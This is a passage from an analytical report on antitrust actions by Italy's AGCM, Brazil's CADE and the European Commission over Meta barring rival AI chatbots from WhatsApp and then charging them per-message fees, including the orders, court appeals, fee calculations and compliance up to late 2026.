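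Poke had no such app to fall back on. Interaction had designed Poke to work inside messaging apps, and the AGCM thought only WhatsApp could give it enough users in Europe.

All this evidence comes from companies that wanted the AGCM to intervene, but it supports the view that the ban threatened small providers much more than ChatGPT. Meta told the AGCM that the new terms affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 accounts using the API in the EU. Those few accounts included most of the outside assistants that WhatsApp users could choose from, though Meta cited the figure to show that the change was minor.

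### Why the AGCM would not wait

Italian law sets nearly the same conditions for interim measures as EU law. The AGCM mainly argued that if Meta AI were the only assistant on WhatsApp during the investigation, people would get used to it and it would build up information about them.

The AGCM supported this with remarks that Mark Zuckerberg had made to investors in April 2025. He said that people could easily switch assistants while the assistants knew nothing about them, but that switching would become harder as an assistant remembered more of their conversations. He also doubted that people would use several assistants for the same purpose. In December, however, Meta told the AGCM that users could switch with little or no difficulty and that they used several chatbots.

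The AGCM also saw urgency because Meta AI alone would be able to learn from conversations on WhatsApp, and because start-ups would have to abandon plans and investments that depended on the app. Meta replied that it did not "at the moment" train its model on Italian users' interactions there, which did not rule out doing so later. Interaction said the ban would make it much harder to raise money just when it needed to grow.

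Meta's best answer was that the share of Italian WhatsApp users who used Meta AI was small and falling. That makes it hard to argue that the assistant was about to lock people in, and the AGCM said little about the decline when it explained the urgency. But the figures come from a period when ChatGPT and Luzia were still on WhatsApp, so they do not show what would happen once Meta AI was the only assistant there.

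The AGCM also rejected Meta's claim that chatbots overloaded WhatsApp. It calculated that rival assistants sent less than 1% of the roughly 150 billion messages exchanged on WhatsApp each day. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of those messages are private chats, and the business API could have tighter limits than the rest of the app. The AGCM's stronger argument was that Meta had provided no real evidence of a technical obstacle and had ignored offers to share the costs. OpenAI said that when it offered staff and money, Meta replied that the issue was strategic priorities.

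Before Meta made service messages free in November 2024, Luzia's payments had grown from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in just over a year, so it is hard to believe that Meta had not noticed chatbots using the API. Meta answered that its pricing had always been meant for ordinary business communication.

### What Italy ordered

The AGCM announced its order on 24 December, two days after adopting it. Meta had to suspend the October terms immediately, so far as they affected Italy, and report within 15 days on what it had done. Meta had asked for at least 20 working days to carry out any measures. The order protected both assistants already on WhatsApp and those that wanted to join.

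The AGCM did not require changes to Meta AI's buttons in WhatsApp. It considered restoring access enough to prevent the damage for now, and left the question of tying to its final decision.

The AGCM could fine Meta up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay. It puts Meta's 2024 revenue at €152 billion, so the maximum would be about €21 million a day.

Meta complied by adding an exception for WhatsApp users with Italian phone numbers. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026) quotes the clause. Phone numbers only roughly indicate where people are, so an Italian living in Berlin could keep using Luzia if she had kept her old number, but a Spanish student in Rome with a Spanish number could not.

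Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025) and said it would appeal (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, *WhatsApp ordered to suspend policy on AI chatbots in Italy*, 2025). Such appeals go to the regional administrative court in Rome. Case A576 is scheduled to end on 31 December 2026.

### Brazil's order of 12 January

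The makers of Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE on 21 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to take full effect, CADE's General Superintendence, which investigates cases, opened an inquiry and imposed an interim measure. The order had three parts:

- Meta had to suspend the ban until CADE made a final decision or lifted the measure.
- It could not introduce other terms that would have similar effects, even indirectly.
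- It had to publish the decision on its website and write to the AI companies it had planned to exclude.

CADE set a fine of 250,000 reais, roughly €40,000, for each day that Meta failed to comply. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about that much every eight seconds, so the fine alone gave it little reason to comply.

The Superintendence found that WhatsApp had more than 150 million users in Brazil and that no competitor seemed able to challenge its position. The complainants said that 99% of Brazilians with smartphones had installed the app and 97% of those opened it daily or almost daily. Brazilian law presumes dominance from a market share of 20%, so CADE did not need to define the market precisely.

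Like the Commission, the Superintendence thought Meta might be using its power in messaging to strengthen its position in AI. It considered a total ban on rival assistants disproportionate when Meta kept its own assistant on WhatsApp.

Gomes, the member of CADE's tribunal who handled Meta's appeal, added a reason specific to countries where mobile data is expensive. Brazilian phone companies often do not count WhatsApp against a customer's data allowance, so someone with a small allowance might use Luzia freely inside WhatsApp but hesitate to use Luzia's own app, which consumes data. The app is therefore a worse substitute for them than for someone with unlimited data.

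### The court suspension

Meta told CADE on 16 January that it was revising its terms to comply, and appealed to CADE's tribunal three days later. An appeal does not suspend an interim measure under CADE's rules, so Meta also went to a federal court in Brasília. By 22 January the court had suspended the measure until the tribunal could rule, and Meta began applying the ban in Brazil.

On 3 March the same court revoked the suspension. The judge, Adverci Rates Mendes de Abreu, re-examined the measure, found it reasonable and proportionate, and said courts should defer to CADE's expertise. A day later the tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's appeal, as CADE (2026) announced.

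Meta had argued before the tribunal that chatbots overloaded the API and had caused three interruptions. Gomes replied that Meta had not shown how the chatbots caused them. He also pointed out that Meta had let existing assistants stay on WhatsApp for three more months, which made little sense if they were an immediate danger, and that nobody had reported damage in Italy since the AGCM's order. Luzia and Zapia cited a 2023 announcement in which Meta invited developers to build AI services for its apps, and Gomes took this as a sign that Meta had encouraged the use it now called unintended.

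The tribunal gave Meta five days to let the excluded assistants return and operate as they had when the Superintendence first intervened. Telling Meta to leave things as they were would not have been enough, because the ban had been in force during the suspension.

### The daily fine

Meta let AI assistants back onto WhatsApp but told CADE that from 11 March it would charge their providers for each message, Digital Policy Alert reported. The Superintendence treated the charge as a breach of the interim measure, and in April the tribunal unanimously agreed. CADE's *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2026), the minutes of the session, records that the daily fine would continue until Meta proved full compliance.

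Meta argued that the measure had never prohibited charging. This was a reasonable reading of the January order, which suspended the ban without mentioning prices. Gomes had also treated paid access as an open question in his March opinion and suggested that the Superintendence study its effects. But the order also prohibited new terms with similar effects, and in March the tribunal had told Meta to restore the assistants' earlier conditions, when their replies were free. CADE concluded that a high enough charge could keep competitors out much as a ban would.

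CADE, Brazil's competition authority, has fined Meta for disobeying a temporary order but has not decided whether the original ban was illegal. Its inquiry will end when it either opens formal proceedings or dismisses the case.

### Dividing Europe between the Commission and Italy

The AGCM had been working on interim measures for nine days when the Commission opened its case on 4 December 2025. The Commission left Italy out of its case, which let the AGCM finish 18 days later. If the Commission had included Italy, assistants there would probably have had to wait for the Commission's order in June.

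The division hurt start-ups that wanted to grow across Europe. The AGCM found that the markets for messaging apps and AI assistants both covered the whole EEA, but an order for Italy could preserve access only to Italian users, and these start-ups had lost WhatsApp everywhere else.

The Commission extended its case to Italy on 15 April 2026, the day it sent Meta its objections to the new fee. The fee is probably the main reason for the extension. The AGCM had designed its order to stop a ban, but Meta had since replaced the ban with the fee across the EEA, so a single case could settle the same question for every country. The extension ended the AGCM's power to apply Article 102 to the new terms, but the AGCM can presumably still decide the tying allegations because they concern different conduct.

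Meta had to defend the same policy before several authorities at once, and any of them could use events elsewhere against it, as Gomes did when he cited WhatsApp's normal operation in Italy. Meta also could not be sure that a change accepted in one country would satisfy authorities in the others.

But the division also helped Meta. It could comply country by country, so the Italian order did not force it to readmit assistants in Spain or Germany. Fighting each order separately also gave Meta several chances to win, and it won in Brazil for a few weeks.

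A company has little chance of preventing such a division. In 2020 the Commission left Italy out of a case against Amazon because the AGCM was already investigating similar conduct. The EU courts dismissed Amazon's challenge to this as inadmissible. The AGCM fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion in 2021, while the Commission settled its own case a year later without a fine. The outcomes for Meta could differ as much if the AGCM rules on tying and the Commission rules on access.

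### Comparing the three authorities

The authorities began in different ways, so the table also counts the days from 15 October 2025, when Meta introduced the terms.

| | Italy (AGCM) | Brazil (CADE) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of harm | Refusal of access, added to an older tying case | Exclusion of rivals, using power in messaging to gain ground in AI | Refusal of access |
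| First step to order | 27 days from opening the interim procedure | 52 days from the complaint | 187 days from opening proceedings |
| New terms to order | 68 days | 89 days | 237 days |
| Remedy | Suspend the ban in Italy | Suspend the ban in Brazil; the tribunal later required free access | Restore free access on the earlier terms |
| Courts | Meta said it would appeal | A federal court suspended the order, then revoked the suspension | Meta's appeal is before the General Court |

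The AGCM had a head start because it already had a case open against Meta and had questioned OpenAI, Meta and the French AI company Mistral between 20 and 23 October, a month before it formally took up the new terms. CADE saved time by letting the Superintendence act first and hearing Meta's appeal afterward.

The supplementary objections about the fee explain only part of the Commission's delay, since its first Statement of Objections took 67 days, more than twice as long as the AGCM's whole interim procedure. The Commission's legal test is almost the same as Italy's, so it does not explain why the Commission was slower. Brazil's test is somewhat easier to meet, as CADE can act against harm that is merely difficult to repair. CADE still uses this power cautiously. Gomes's office found 80 cases in which someone had requested an interim measure, and CADE had granted one in 26 of them.

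Because Italy acted quickly, assistants already on WhatsApp could keep serving people with Italian numbers after 15 January, while those in the rest of the EEA had to stop. Brazil's order came almost as quickly, but a court suspended it, which let Meta impose the ban there anyway. By the time CADE won, Meta was preparing to charge a fee.

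## Did Meta's access fee shut rivals out as the ban had?

The access fee Meta introduced in early 2026 probably shut out free assistants with regular users, as the ban had. One active user could cost a provider more in fees than a premium AI subscription brings in. But unlike the ban, the fee still let providers run a small trial or serve subscribers who wrote only occasionally.

### How Meta charged

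Meta started charging in Italy, where the AGCM's order already stopped it from applying the ban. From 16 February 2026, AI Providers had to pay $0.0691, or €0.0572, for each service message to a user there, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. On 4 March, Meta announced it would admit assistants in the rest of the EEA for a fee, starting a week later. The European rates ran from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country code of the user's phone number.

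Meta's pricing page for AI Providers, as updated on 15 October 2026, gives these dates:

| Users' country | Meta charged from | Meta charged until |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 February 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| The other 29 EEA countries | 11 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| Brazil | 11 March 2026 | Still charging in October 2026 |
| Türkiye | No charge since access began on 15 October 2026 | – |

The fee applied for 86 days in Italy and 63 days in the rest of the EEA. In Brazil, Meta still listed the fee six months after CADE's tribunal ruled that it breached the interim measure.

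Meta charged for each message, even when an answer took several. In Meta's example, a provider whose assistant responds to one prompt with three messages in five minutes pays three times. If an assistant asked "For how many people?" before giving a recipe, its provider would pay twice. Providers could save money by putting everything into one long message, but people don't usually write that way on WhatsApp.

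The version of the page that Meta published on 4 March confirmed that other businesses could still reply free of charge within 24 hours of a user's message. Meta would therefore charge OpenAI for a reply from ChatGPT in that period, but would not charge an airline whose bot sent the same reply.

The offer was also temporary. Dataconomy reported that Meta would admit assistants in Europe for 12 months because it wanted to remove the need for immediate intervention by the Commission. A start-up that spent money winning back its WhatsApp users could not be sure of keeping them after March 2027, when the main investigation might well still be running.

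### What one user cost

The cost depends mainly on how much a person uses the assistant. This table assumes a 30-day month and one message per reply:

| Replies a day | Messages a month | Lowest European rate | Italy's February rate | Highest European rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | €1.47 | €1.72 | €3.97 |
| 5 | 150 | €7.35 | €8.58 | €19.85 |
| 20 | 600 | €29.40 | €34.32 | €79.38 |

Twenty replies a day is heavy use, but plausible for someone who plans a trip or practices Spanish with an assistant. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* reports that conversations with AI assistants typically involve dozens of messages.

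Meta's own subscription, Meta One, costs $7.99 or $19.99 a month, according to Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans*. The plans combine extra features on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook with more AI capacity. Meta's two prices for Italy imply a rate of about $1.21 to the euro, so the more expensive plan costs about €16.55. A rival that charged that much and spent all of it on Meta's fee could send a subscriber about 11 replies a day in the cheapest countries and four in the most expensive. It would have nothing left to pay for the AI model, staff or taxes.

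Free users are a bigger problem, because they bring in little or nothing. An assistant that sells a €20 monthly subscription to one user in 20, and has no other income, earns an average of €1 a month per user. That pays for 20 replies at the lowest rate or seven at the highest. Advertising could add to this, but a user who gets five replies a day would have to generate at least €7.35 a month to cover the fee.

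### More than the cost of the AI

The fee was also high compared with the cost of producing an answer. Meta now sells businesses its own AI agent, which answers their customers on WhatsApp. It began charging for the agent on 1 August 2026, according to Business Today's *WhatsApp introduces token based pricing for AI Agents from August 1* (2026). The price depends on tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

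Zernio's *Meta Business Agent Pricing* gives the price as $2 per million tokens and estimates that a typical message uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, so each costs the business about four to five US cents. The business pays no separate charge for the message. At the exchange rate above, the AI Provider fee was between 6 and 16 cents, and the provider still had to pay for its own model. Meta therefore asked its rivals to pay more to deliver an answer than it later charged businesses to write and deliver one.

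The two prices come from different months, and Meta may have kept the agent cheap to attract customers. But a rival's model could cost much less than four cents a message. If an exchange about a recipe used 3,000 tokens, including the earlier messages in the chat, it would cost 0.6 cents at Meta's price. The fee would be about ten times that in the countries where it was lowest.

### The price of an advertisement

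Meta seems to have taken the AI fees from its price list for marketing messages, because three of them match marketing rates exactly. BulkGate's *WhatsApp conversation-based pricing* lists a marketing rate of €0.0572 for Italy, the same as the Italian AI fee, and €0.1323 for the Netherlands, the same as the highest AI fee in Europe. The lowest AI fee, €0.0490, is the marketing rate that Chatarmin's *WhatsApp Business Costs 2026* gives for a group of western European countries that includes Austria.

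If so, an assistant paid as much to answer a question as a shop pays to send an advertisement. A shop might send a customer four advertisements a month and hope that one leads to a sale. An assistant might send the same person 600 replies in that time, most of which earn it nothing, so a price that is reasonable for advertisers can easily be prohibitive for an assistant.

BulkGate's table also shows what Meta charged for replies before making them free in November 2024. A business paid a single charge for all its replies to a user over 24 hours, which was €0.0319 in Italy and €0.0738 in the Netherlands. Someone who used an assistant every day would have cost the provider at most €0.96 a month in Italy or €2.21 in the Netherlands. At 20 replies a day, the 2026 fee came to about 36 times as much in both countries.

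### The supplementary Statement of Objections

The Commission responded to Meta's new policy on 15 April 2026 with a Supplementary Statement of Objections. It provisionally found that readmitting assistants for a fee had the same effect as the ban. In *WhatsApp soll zugänglich bleiben für KI-Assistenten anderer Anbieter* (2026), the European Commission warned that the policy could prevent competitors from entering the market for AI assistants or expanding in it. The Commission intended to order Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, when replies were free.

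A price that makes it pointless for ChatGPT to use WhatsApp leaves users with Meta AI, just as a ban does. If only the wording of the contract mattered in law, a dominant company could escape a finding of abuse by replacing a ban with a prohibitive price. Ribera said in April that replacing the legal ban with prices that had a similar effect did not change the Commission's preliminary view.

This argument holds only if rivals really could not afford the fee, and the Commission's announcement did not include a calculation. In June, Ribera said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but Chan reported that she gave no further details. The figures above suggest that she was right about free assistants, but they don't show that every provider would have lost money on every user.

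According to Schrepel, the published decision treats the fee as "equivalent to a refusal to provide access". This lets the Commission apply the same *Android Auto* reasoning to both the ban and the fee. But it also commits the Commission to claiming more than that the fee was too high. If competitors can stay in the market despite an unfair fee, calling it a refusal goes too far.

### Did the assistants come back?

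The best evidence would be how many assistants returned while the fee applied and how many messages they sent. If most of the banned assistants returned and kept their users, the fee was not equivalent to a ban.

The AI assistant Poke apparently stayed off WhatsApp in Europe after Meta introduced the fee, since the company behind it announced its return there only after the Commission's order. Marvin von Hagen, whose company makes Poke, called the fee "vexatious pricing" and said it made operating on WhatsApp just as impossible as the ban had, eWeek reported, citing Reuters. His company had complained to the Commission, so he had a reason to say this, but Poke's absence is consistent with his claim.

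Price alone does not explain that delay. Meta had stopped charging in Europe on 13 May, for what was meant to be a month of negotiations with the Commission. *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee* (Crofts, 2026) reported that the Commission welcomed the suspension as equivalent to what it would impose in an interim order. Poke could have returned then without paying, but it would have risked losing access or facing the fee again a few weeks later. A start-up needs to know that access will last, so even a low fee might not have brought assistants back if they expected it to change.

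On 9 June, Ribera said that, because of the fee, access "remains, in practice, blocked" for rivals. That was misleading, because the fee had been suspended for almost four weeks. Her concern was still reasonable, since the free month was about to end and Meta had not promised to extend it.

Italy is a better test of the fee, because assistants that were already on WhatsApp never had to leave. They could serve people with Italian numbers for free until 15 February and had to pay from the next day. If their WhatsApp messages fell sharply in the following weeks while use of their own apps stayed steady, the fee would be the obvious explanation.

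Meta should be able to count the paid messages each assistant sent because, according to its documentation, its systems put assistants' messages in a separate category, labeled "AI_BOT" in the analytics that providers receive. If the assistants had returned in large numbers, Meta would have had good reason to show this to the Commission. MLex reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument in its decision that the fee had restored meaningful access, which suggests that Meta's evidence was weak or that the Commission gave it little weight.

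Unlike Poke, OpenAI could probably have afforded the fee, but it might still have chosen not to pay. Sending five replies a day to each of a million European users would have cost it between €7.35 million and €19.85 million a month. It could serve the same people through its own app without paying Meta, so the sensible choice was probably to try to move them there and give up those who stayed on WhatsApp. The fee could therefore harm competition on WhatsApp even if OpenAI could afford it.

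Unlike the ban, the fee let small companies test an assistant on WhatsApp. In the cheapest countries, a start-up could run a trial with 500 people, each receiving five replies a day, for about €3,700 a month. But a successful trial would have led to a much larger bill, so this was of little use to a company that planned to grow by attracting users who didn't pay.

### Should AI companies pay as other businesses do?

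Meta argues that WhatsApp's business service is a paid product and that AI companies should not get it free. Before the Italian fee took effect, a spokesperson said that where the law required Meta to allow chatbots, it was introducing prices for "the companies that choose to use our platform" to provide them, according to Neowin. After the June order, Meta complained that European businesses would have to subsidize OpenAI.

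Meta has a point, because running the API costs money and assistants, unlike airlines, can send many messages without ever buying an advertisement or a delivery notice. If Meta has to carry unlimited messages for companies that pay nothing, its paying customers may bear some of the cost.

A fee doesn't necessarily drive assistants away. Before replies became free, Luzia was paying Meta more than $1 million a month and still stayed on WhatsApp. We don't know whether it was making a profit or relying on its investors.

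Meta's argument may support charging assistants something, since they buy no advertisements, but it does not justify charging them the advertising rate for every reply. Between February and May 2026, other businesses paid nothing for the messages that Meta charged AI companies for. With five replies per conversation, the new fee at Italian prices would have been about nine times what Luzia used to pay.

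The Commission answers that Meta had offered the service on the old terms voluntarily and gave no convincing reason for changing them. This is a good argument against a sudden ban, but a weaker one against charging at all. Companies often give a service away while it is new and start charging once people depend on it. A dominant company has less freedom to do this to its competitors, but it would be strange if it could never start charging for a free service.

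Meta's argument has since become stronger. Since 1 October 2026, ordinary businesses have also had to pay for replies beyond a free monthly quota (Neerman, 2026, *WhatsApp customer service will become a paid service for online stores*). Meta can no longer be accused of charging only its rivals for replies, and it can now say that the order gives assistants for free something that a small online shop has to pay for.

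### What would a lawful fee be?

The Commission restored the price that had applied before Meta changed its terms, which was zero. It did not calculate whether zero was fair or decide what fee would be lawful. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set the price of access at zero. In the main investigation, the Commission may have to argue about costs.

Since *Android Auto* ties payment partly to actual costs, the natural starting point for a WhatsApp fee is the extra cost of carrying assistants' messages. To use invented figures, if assistants sent 100 million messages a month and the additional servers and support staff cost Meta €200,000 a month, each message would cost Meta 0.2 cents. With a 50% margin, Meta would charge 0.3 cents, and a user who received 600 replies a month would cost the provider €1.80 instead of at least €29.40.

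Meta controls most of the information needed to work out what it costs to serve Luzia. It can count the messages exactly, but private chats, business messages and Meta AI also use WhatsApp's servers, so someone has to decide how much of the server cost to assign to Luzia. Meta would have an incentive to assign a large share to its rivals. The Commission can demand the accounts, but going through them could take months.

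Charging assistants the same as other businesses would be much simpler, but it could still shut them out. Vonage, which sells access to the API, says replies now cost the same as utility messages such as order updates. In BulkGate's older table, the utility rate was €0.0347 in Italy and €0.0663 in the Netherlands. At those rates, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the provider about €21 or €40 a month. An airline can absorb the charge because it sends each passenger only a few replies and sells them a ticket.

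EU competition law also has a test for dominant companies that supply their own competitors. In *TeliaSonera*, one of the cases on unfair access terms that Schrepel lists, a Swedish telecoms company sold other providers access to its network while selling broadband to consumers itself. The test is roughly whether an equally efficient competitor could pay for access and still cover its costs at the dominant company's retail price. If it could not, the dominant company is squeezing its competitors' margins.

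This test, applied mechanically to WhatsApp, would forbid any fee. Meta AI's basic service is free, so a competitor that matched its price and paid Meta even a tenth of a cent per message would lose money on every reply. That result can't be right, because companies offer free assistants hoping to earn money later from subscriptions or advertising. A better version of the test would be whether Meta AI could survive paying the same fee out of the revenue from its own users. Meta should not expect Luzia to run a free assistant on terms that Meta itself would not accept.

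Meta's charge until November 2024 is probably the best practical starting point. Meta set it when its own assistant was not yet available on WhatsApp in the EU, so it had less reason to choose a price that would keep competitors out. Luzia grew while paying it. The old charge also suits conversation better, because follow-up questions cost nothing extra. At the old Italian rate, an assistant that earned an average of €1 a month per user could just cover the charge for someone who wrote every day, before paying for its model.

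That would still be a tight margin, and the old rate was not based on assistants' costs either. Meta might reasonably want to charge more to a provider whose users send hundreds of messages a day, while a start-up might need a free quota before it has any income. A lawful fee could include both, but it would have to stay in place long enough for a company to build a business on it, which a 12-month offer did not allow.

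## What did the June 2026 order require, and what has happened since?

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival general-purpose assistants to WhatsApp on the terms in force before 15 October 2025, when Meta did not charge for their replies. Meta appears to have complied. It has not charged assistants for replies to users in the EEA since 13 May, and at least two of the excluded services, Poke and ChatGPT, have returned. But Meta is challenging the order in court, and its contract still bars assistants wherever the law does not require Meta to admit them.

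### The last attempt to settle

Meta said the free month that began on 13 May would give it and the Commission time to reach a "quick and fair" outcome, according to The Star's *Meta seeks to avoid EU fine with free WhatsApp access* (2026). The Commission had threatened an interim order rather than the fine mentioned in that headline. A fine could follow only if Meta disobeyed the order or lost the main investigation.

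Meta also offered a compromise. It would let assistants send a certain number of messages free and charge them above that limit, according to unnamed sources in Aaj News' *Meta offers AI rival chatbots limited free WhatsApp access*. The Commission said the offer should leave room for further talks, but smaller competitors were unimpressed.

A limit would have dealt with Meta's complaint about giving OpenAI free access, because ChatGPT would reach it long before a new start-up did. Whether it would have helped start-ups depends on its size. A hypothetical limit of one million free messages a month would cover about 6,700 people receiving five replies a day each. A successful start-up would soon pass that and have to pay to keep growing.

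### What Meta has to do

The order covers assistants that were on WhatsApp before, new ones and, as Ribera pointed out, those still in development. The old contract also let newcomers join, because it had no special rule for assistants.

Free access mainly means free service messages, which MLex lists among the conditions Meta must restore. Meta can still charge assistants for template messages, as it did before the ban.

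Meta had five working days to comply, so the deadline was probably 16 June. It must then maintain access on the same terms. Meta's general contract lets it drop any business customer without a reason on 30 days' notice, but it could hardly use that right against ChatGPT while the order applies. It can presumably still remove an assistant that sends spam or breaks another rule that applies to all businesses.

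The order does not change Meta AI's button or search bar placement, and it gives rival assistants no right to serve users outside the EEA. When the European Commission announced the order, it did not mention refunds for the fees that assistant providers had paid between February and May.

### Until June 2029 at the latest

The order ends when the Commission reaches a final decision in the main investigation or, at the latest, in June 2029. It needs an end date because Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 allows interim measures only for a specified period, though the Commission can renew them if necessary.

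The order's three-year term may end before the Commission decides the case. Ribera said she hoped to reach a decision before then, but such investigations last almost four years on average. At that pace, this one, which began in December 2025, would end in late 2029, a few months after the order expires. The Commission would then have to renew the order or risk letting Meta charge again shortly before the final decision.

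### Fines and daily payments

If Meta breaches the order intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total revenue in the previous business year. The Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of Meta's average daily revenue until it complies. Steptoe explains that the fine is meant to punish and deter, while the daily payments are meant to pressure the company to comply.

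Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the maximum fine for a breach in 2026 would be about $20 billion, and the maximum daily payment would be about $27.5 million. The Commission can set much lower amounts.

Meta would have little financial reason to disobey the order. At its highest European rate, the fee would have brought in just under €20 million a month from an assistant that sent five replies a day to each of a million users. A single day of penalty payments at the maximum rate would cost Meta more than that.

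In Brazil, where the daily fine is only about €40,000, Meta was still charging assistants in October. The size of the penalties probably helps explain why Meta acted differently there, although Meta also argued that the Brazilian measure had never prohibited charging.

These penalties apply only to a breach of the order. The Commission would have to complete the main investigation and find an infringement before it could fine Meta for abusing a dominant position.

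### Who pays for free access?

Meta objects that OpenAI and other very large companies now get a paid product free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Chan reported this objection and Meta's plan to appeal on the day of the order.

Although OpenAI can afford to pay something, Meta was not charging other businesses for their replies in June either. The order put ChatGPT in the same position as an airline's customer-service bot, except that the airline was more likely to pay for template messages as well.

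Whether other businesses subsidize OpenAI also depends on how Meta sets its prices. If assistants' traffic raises WhatsApp's costs and Meta passes them on, a hotel ends up paying for some of ChatGPT's messages. If Meta instead charges what its customers are willing to pay, readmitting ChatGPT should not change the hotel's bill. In a notice to developers about its late-2026 price changes, Meta (2026) said it wanted to ensure that "pricing reflects the value these messages deliver to businesses". That sounds more like the second approach, and Meta did not mention the cost of carrying assistants' messages.

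For now, the amounts are probably small for Meta. If assistants sent five replies a day to a million Italians, those messages would be worth about €63 million a year at the rate for an order update in BulkGate's older price table (€0.0347). That is less than 0.04% of Meta's revenue, and the cost of delivering the messages is presumably lower than the price. With 50 million users across Europe, the amount would no longer be trivial.

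The Commission has a good answer to the charge of regulatory overreach, which is that Meta only has to return to what it did before. That answer does not settle who should pay in the long run, a question the order leaves to the main investigation.

### Reactions from the complainants and the United States

The Interaction Company, which makes Poke and was one of the complainants, said it was "very happy" with the decision, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026).

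The US government does not appear to have responded publicly to the order, though Bloomberg Law had said in February that tension with the Trump administration was possible. Ribera seemed to anticipate criticism in June, when she said that EU rules "do not care about nationality" and that American companies could use the order too.

The order restricts one American company, Meta, and helps several others, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, so it is hard to describe it as protecting Europe from American competition. The US government could still object to the EU telling Meta how to run its service, but it would be siding with Meta against other American companies.

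### Did Meta comply, and which assistants returned?

When Steptoe wrote about the order, the deadline had passed but nobody had publicly confirmed that Meta had restored access. Meta's documentation for AI Providers, updated on 15 October, is fairly good evidence that it did. According to the documentation, assistants may serve users in all 30 EEA countries, and their providers have paid nothing for replies there since 13 May. The order therefore took effect directly after the free month, and Meta did not reintroduce the fee.

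Poke came back to WhatsApp in Europe two days after the order. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe after EU forces Meta to open* reported that ChatGPT followed on 13 July, almost five weeks after the order. People can send it text, pictures and voice messages and ask it to make images, and they don't need a ChatGPT account. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI was introducing the service gradually, so it worked for some users before others.

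Like Poke's maker, OpenAI could have returned in May without paying. It may have waited for lasting access, or needed time to prepare the service, which lets people link their WhatsApp and ChatGPT accounts and keep the same chat history in both.

OpenAI confirms on its help page *1-800-ChatGPT*, named after the WhatsApp contact, that the service is available again in the EEA and that usage limits apply. Even with free delivery over WhatsApp, OpenAI still has to pay to run the model, and a person without an account may bring it no income.

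ChatGPT's availability on WhatsApp depends on the country code of the user's number. Meta's documentation also lists the permitted countries by code. An American student in Paris who keeps her American number therefore probably cannot use ChatGPT on WhatsApp, though she lives in the area the order is meant to protect.

It is less clear whether Copilot and Perplexity have returned. The Decoder mentioned them in July only as services that Meta had removed. Their absence would not by itself show that Meta is obstructing them, because both can reach people in other ways and may have decided that WhatsApp is not worth the effort. OpenAI evidently thinks messaging apps are worth it, since it was also launching ChatGPT on Kakao's messenger in South Korea and on Viber in other markets.

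### The October 2026 charge for all businesses

On 1 October 2026 Meta began charging businesses for service messages, which had been free since November 2024. It charges the same rates as for utility and authentication templates in the user's country, but without their volume discounts. Neerman reported that businesses get a free monthly quota, but Meta's notice to developers describes a charge for every service message except those sent soon after a user arrives through certain advertisements.

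Charging assistants in the EEA in the same way would have conflicted with the order, which ties their terms to those of October 2025. Meta avoided the conflict by exempting them. The treatment of a reply now depends on both the sender and the user's country:

| User's country | Reply from an ordinary business | Reply from a general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EEA | Charged since 1 October 2026 | Free since 13 May 2026 |
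| Brazil | Charged since 1 October 2026 | Charged since 11 March 2026, at special rates |
| Türkiye | Charged since 1 October 2026 | Free since 15 October 2026 |
| Elsewhere | Charged since 1 October 2026 | Not permitted |

Meta allows assistants only where it believes it is legally required to, so Türkiye's inclusion on the list suggests that an authority or court there has also intervened.

The EEA exemption for AI Providers may have a gap, because it covers only service messages. Before October 2025, businesses could also send utility templates, such as order updates, for free within 24 hours of the user's last message. Meta now charges for these. If it applies that charge to assistants in the EEA, it is arguably not offering quite the same terms as before. This matters little in practice, because an assistant can send the same information as a service message within the same 24 hours.

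The Commission does not appear to have reacted publicly to the October charge. It has little reason to object to the exemption, which gives assistants the free replies the Commission ordered.

#### A stronger objection for Meta

At the older Italian rate, a hotel would now pay about €35 for 1,000 replies to its guests, while OpenAI would pay Meta nothing for 1,000 replies from ChatGPT.

But Meta created this difference itself. It announced the charge on 1 July, three weeks after the order, so it must have known that assistants in the EEA would be exempt. The charge applies worldwide, so Meta probably did not introduce it just to make a point about the Commission.

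The charge also reverses the incentives in the contract. Until this year, a company with an unusual AI service wanted to avoid being classed as an "AI Provider", because Meta could then ban it or make it pay. In the EEA, AI Providers now get free replies, so a travel agency whose bot also translates menus and helps with homework might save money if Meta classed it as a general-purpose assistant. Meta decides which companies qualify, and it now has a financial reason to keep their number small.

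#### Meta's own business agent

The new charge could raise a separate competition problem. According to The Irish Times, Meta launched its AI agent for businesses a few days before the June order, at a price that includes message delivery. A business that uses another company's AI pays that company for the AI and also pays Meta for each message.

Meta published a comparison for Brazil, where delivery cost only 0.68 US cents:

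| AI used to answer customers in Brazil | Total cost per message |
|---|---|
| Another company's simpler AI | About 2–3 cents |
| Another company's more complex AI | About 9–10 cents |
| Meta's agent | About 4–5 cents |

These estimates from Meta suggest that a simple outside bot can still be cheaper there. Outside bots may compare less favorably in Europe. At the older Italian rate, delivery alone would cost about four US cents, almost as much as Meta charges for an answer from its agent with delivery included. Another company would have to provide its AI for almost nothing to match that price.

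The June order does not solve this problem, because it protects general-purpose assistants but not companies that supply AI for customer service. ChatGPT could therefore have free access to WhatsApp while a hotel that uses an OpenAI model to answer guests pays Meta for every reply.

### The appeal to the General Court

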